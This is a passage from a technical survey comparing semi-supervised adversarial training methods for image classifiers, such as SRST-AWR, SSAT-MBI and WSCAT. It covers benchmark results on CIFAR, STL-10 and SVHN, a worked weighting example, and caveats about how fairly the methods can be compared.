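Several newer methods keep a good pseudo-labeller and change the adversarial stage. The table compares them on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, 8% of the total. Yang and colleagues ran the 2023 networks and Ye and colleagues ran the 2024 networks, all of which are WideResNet-28-5. WSCAT, from 2025, uses the wider WideResNet-28-10.

| Method | Pseudo-labeller | Clean | AutoAttack |
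|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training (2023 run) | Few-label classifier | 79.77 | 46.69 |
| Robust self-training (2023 run) | FixMatch | 83.41 | 49.32 |
| Robust self-training (2024 run) | FixMatch | 82.65 | 50.68 |
| SRST-AWR (2023) | FixMatch | 84.56 | 51.72 |
| SSAT-MBI (2024) | FixMatch | 83.31 | 51.21 |
| SSAT-MBI with SRST-AWR's weight (2024) | FixMatch | 84.61 | 52.00 |
| WSCAT (2025) | Mean Teacher | 80.93 | 52.23 |
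| TRADES with all 50,000 labels (2023 run) | – | 83.90 | 51.72 |

SRST-AWR matches the accuracy of TRADES trained with all the labels under AutoAttack and is slightly more accurate on clean images. The comparison uses only one TRADES run, and stronger supervised methods score higher. Yang and colleagues say in one place that they chose each network by its robust accuracy on the test set, and in another that they used a validation set. Choosing on the test set would make all their scores a little too high.

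SRST-AWR learns from FixMatch's soft probabilities and gives each unlabelled picture its own weight in the stability term. With $t$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the robust network's, the weight is

$$w = \tfrac12\sum_c t_c(x)\,p_c(x) + \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_c t_c(x)\,p_c(\hat x)\Big).$$

The weight is high when the network's output is close to the teacher's on the clean picture but not on the attacked one. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the network outputs (0.8, 0.2) for the clean picture. If an attack changes the network's output to (0.4, 0.6), the weight is 0.66. If the attack doesn't change the output, the weight is 0.50.

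With 500 labels, SRST-AWR reached 50.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.93% when every picture had a weight of 1. So the adversarial stage still matters even when the pseudo-labels are accurate. But setting all the weights to 1 also strengthens the stability term, which may account for part of the gap.

The benefit is larger on STL-10, as one might hope given its many unlabelled images. With 1,000 labels, SRST-AWR scored 69.99% under AutoAttack, UAT++ 40.08% and robust self-training 34.00%, the last two with classifiers trained on few labels. In another test with 1,000 labels, SRST-AWR without its weighting scored 63.41%, so most of the lead probably comes from FixMatch and its soft labels. Luo and colleagues reported 47.21% for DynACL++ on STL-10, using a standard linear probe on a ResNet-18. That encoder was frozen and smaller, so the difference is hard to interpret.

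Ye and colleagues changed the attack used in training. Their method, SSAT-MBI, first runs PGD, then moves the result back along the straight line towards the clean picture until the wrong class leads by no more than a chosen margin. It finds this point by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes only a few forward passes. Pictures near the boundary between classes therefore get weaker attacks. The loss also includes the original PGD picture, because training on the weaker attacks alone gives less protection against AutoAttack. The attack budget rises from 0 to 10/255 over the first 70 epochs and then returns to 8/255.

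The two ideas together add 0.53 points to robust self-training on CIFAR-10. That is less than the 1.36-point gap between the two teams' runs of robust self-training with FixMatch, so the training recipe affects the result more than the two ideas do. On CIFAR-100, where all five methods used FixMatch and 4,000 labels, AutoAttack accuracy ranged only from 25.10% to 26.39%, and plain robust self-training beat SRST-AWR. Results on SVHN varied more, from 45.00% to 53.21%.

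Comparing CIFAR-100 results across papers gives a rough check on the effect of the pseudo-labeller. With the same WideResNet-28-8 and number of labels, Yang and colleagues measured 14.65% for robust self-training and 19.69% for UAT++ using few-label classifiers, while Ye and colleagues measured 26.18% and 25.75% using FixMatch. The FixMatch classifier was right on only 59.72% of clean test images, so even mediocre pseudo-labels can help a lot. The comparison is less convincing on SVHN, where robust self-training gained almost seven points but UAT++ lost more than one.

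WSCAT brings contrastive learning back, but in the adversarial stage instead of in pretraining. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that ordinary attacks disturb only some of the fragile features, so the network can go on relying on the rest. Their attack therefore has an additional aim:

$$\max_{\hat x}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{con}}(\hat x, x).$$

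The positives in this contrastive loss are all the images in the batch that the network currently assigns to the same class as $x$. The attack perturbs $x$ to push its features away from those of the whole group, and training pulls them back. Unlike ACL's loss, this loss groups images by class, although it uses the network's predictions in place of labels.

The pseudo-labels come from Mean Teacher, which uses a slowly updated average of the network's weights to guide training. In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues replaced Mean Teacher with a classifier trained on few labels and scored each version by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean pictures and under four attacks. ImageNet32-100 contains small pictures from 100 ImageNet classes.

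| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 49.21 | 20.92 | 5.71 |
| WSCAT with a few-label classifier | 54.88 | 23.83 | 7.09 |
| WSCAT with Mean Teacher | 59.40 | 27.43 | 10.59 |

Better pseudo-labels account for 44% of WSCAT's lead over robust self-training on CIFAR-10, and their share is larger on the harder tasks, at 55% on CIFAR-100 and 72% on ImageNet32-100. The WSCAT study counts labels more strictly than Wu's, because it takes its validation images from the 4,000 labelled ones. WSCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 58.52% under PGD to 52.23% under AutoAttack, twice the drop for robust self-training, so PGD overstates WSCAT's advantage.

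### When labels are plentiful

When a developer has all of CIFAR-10's labels, the pseudo-labeller for extra unlabelled pictures is already good. Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce the number of extra pictures instead of improving the pseudo-labeller.

Their best selection method clusters the feature vectors of the unlabelled pictures with k-means and compares each picture's distances to the two nearest cluster centres. A picture at distances 3.0 and 3.1 probably lies near a boundary between classes, so the method selects it over one at 1.0 and 4.0. It then adds some randomly chosen pictures, because training only on pictures near boundaries leads to overfitting.

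With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.2% without extra images and 58.6% with 500,000 images from the web. Using a fifth of the web images gave 57.8% when the method selected them and 54.2% when they were selected at random. Training with the smaller set took 14.8 hours instead of 28.5.

Most of that time saving comes from stopping earlier. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on all the web pictures for the same 100 epochs, with each epoch covering 50,000 pictures, the network reached 57.6%, almost the same as with the selected fifth. Selection helped more with a million generated pictures, reaching 57.2% against 55.9% without selection for the same length of training. The team also adjusted the image generator to produce pictures near the boundary directly. With a fifth as many pictures, the network then reached 57.4%, and the whole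 process, including generation, took 15.7 hours instead of 61.0.
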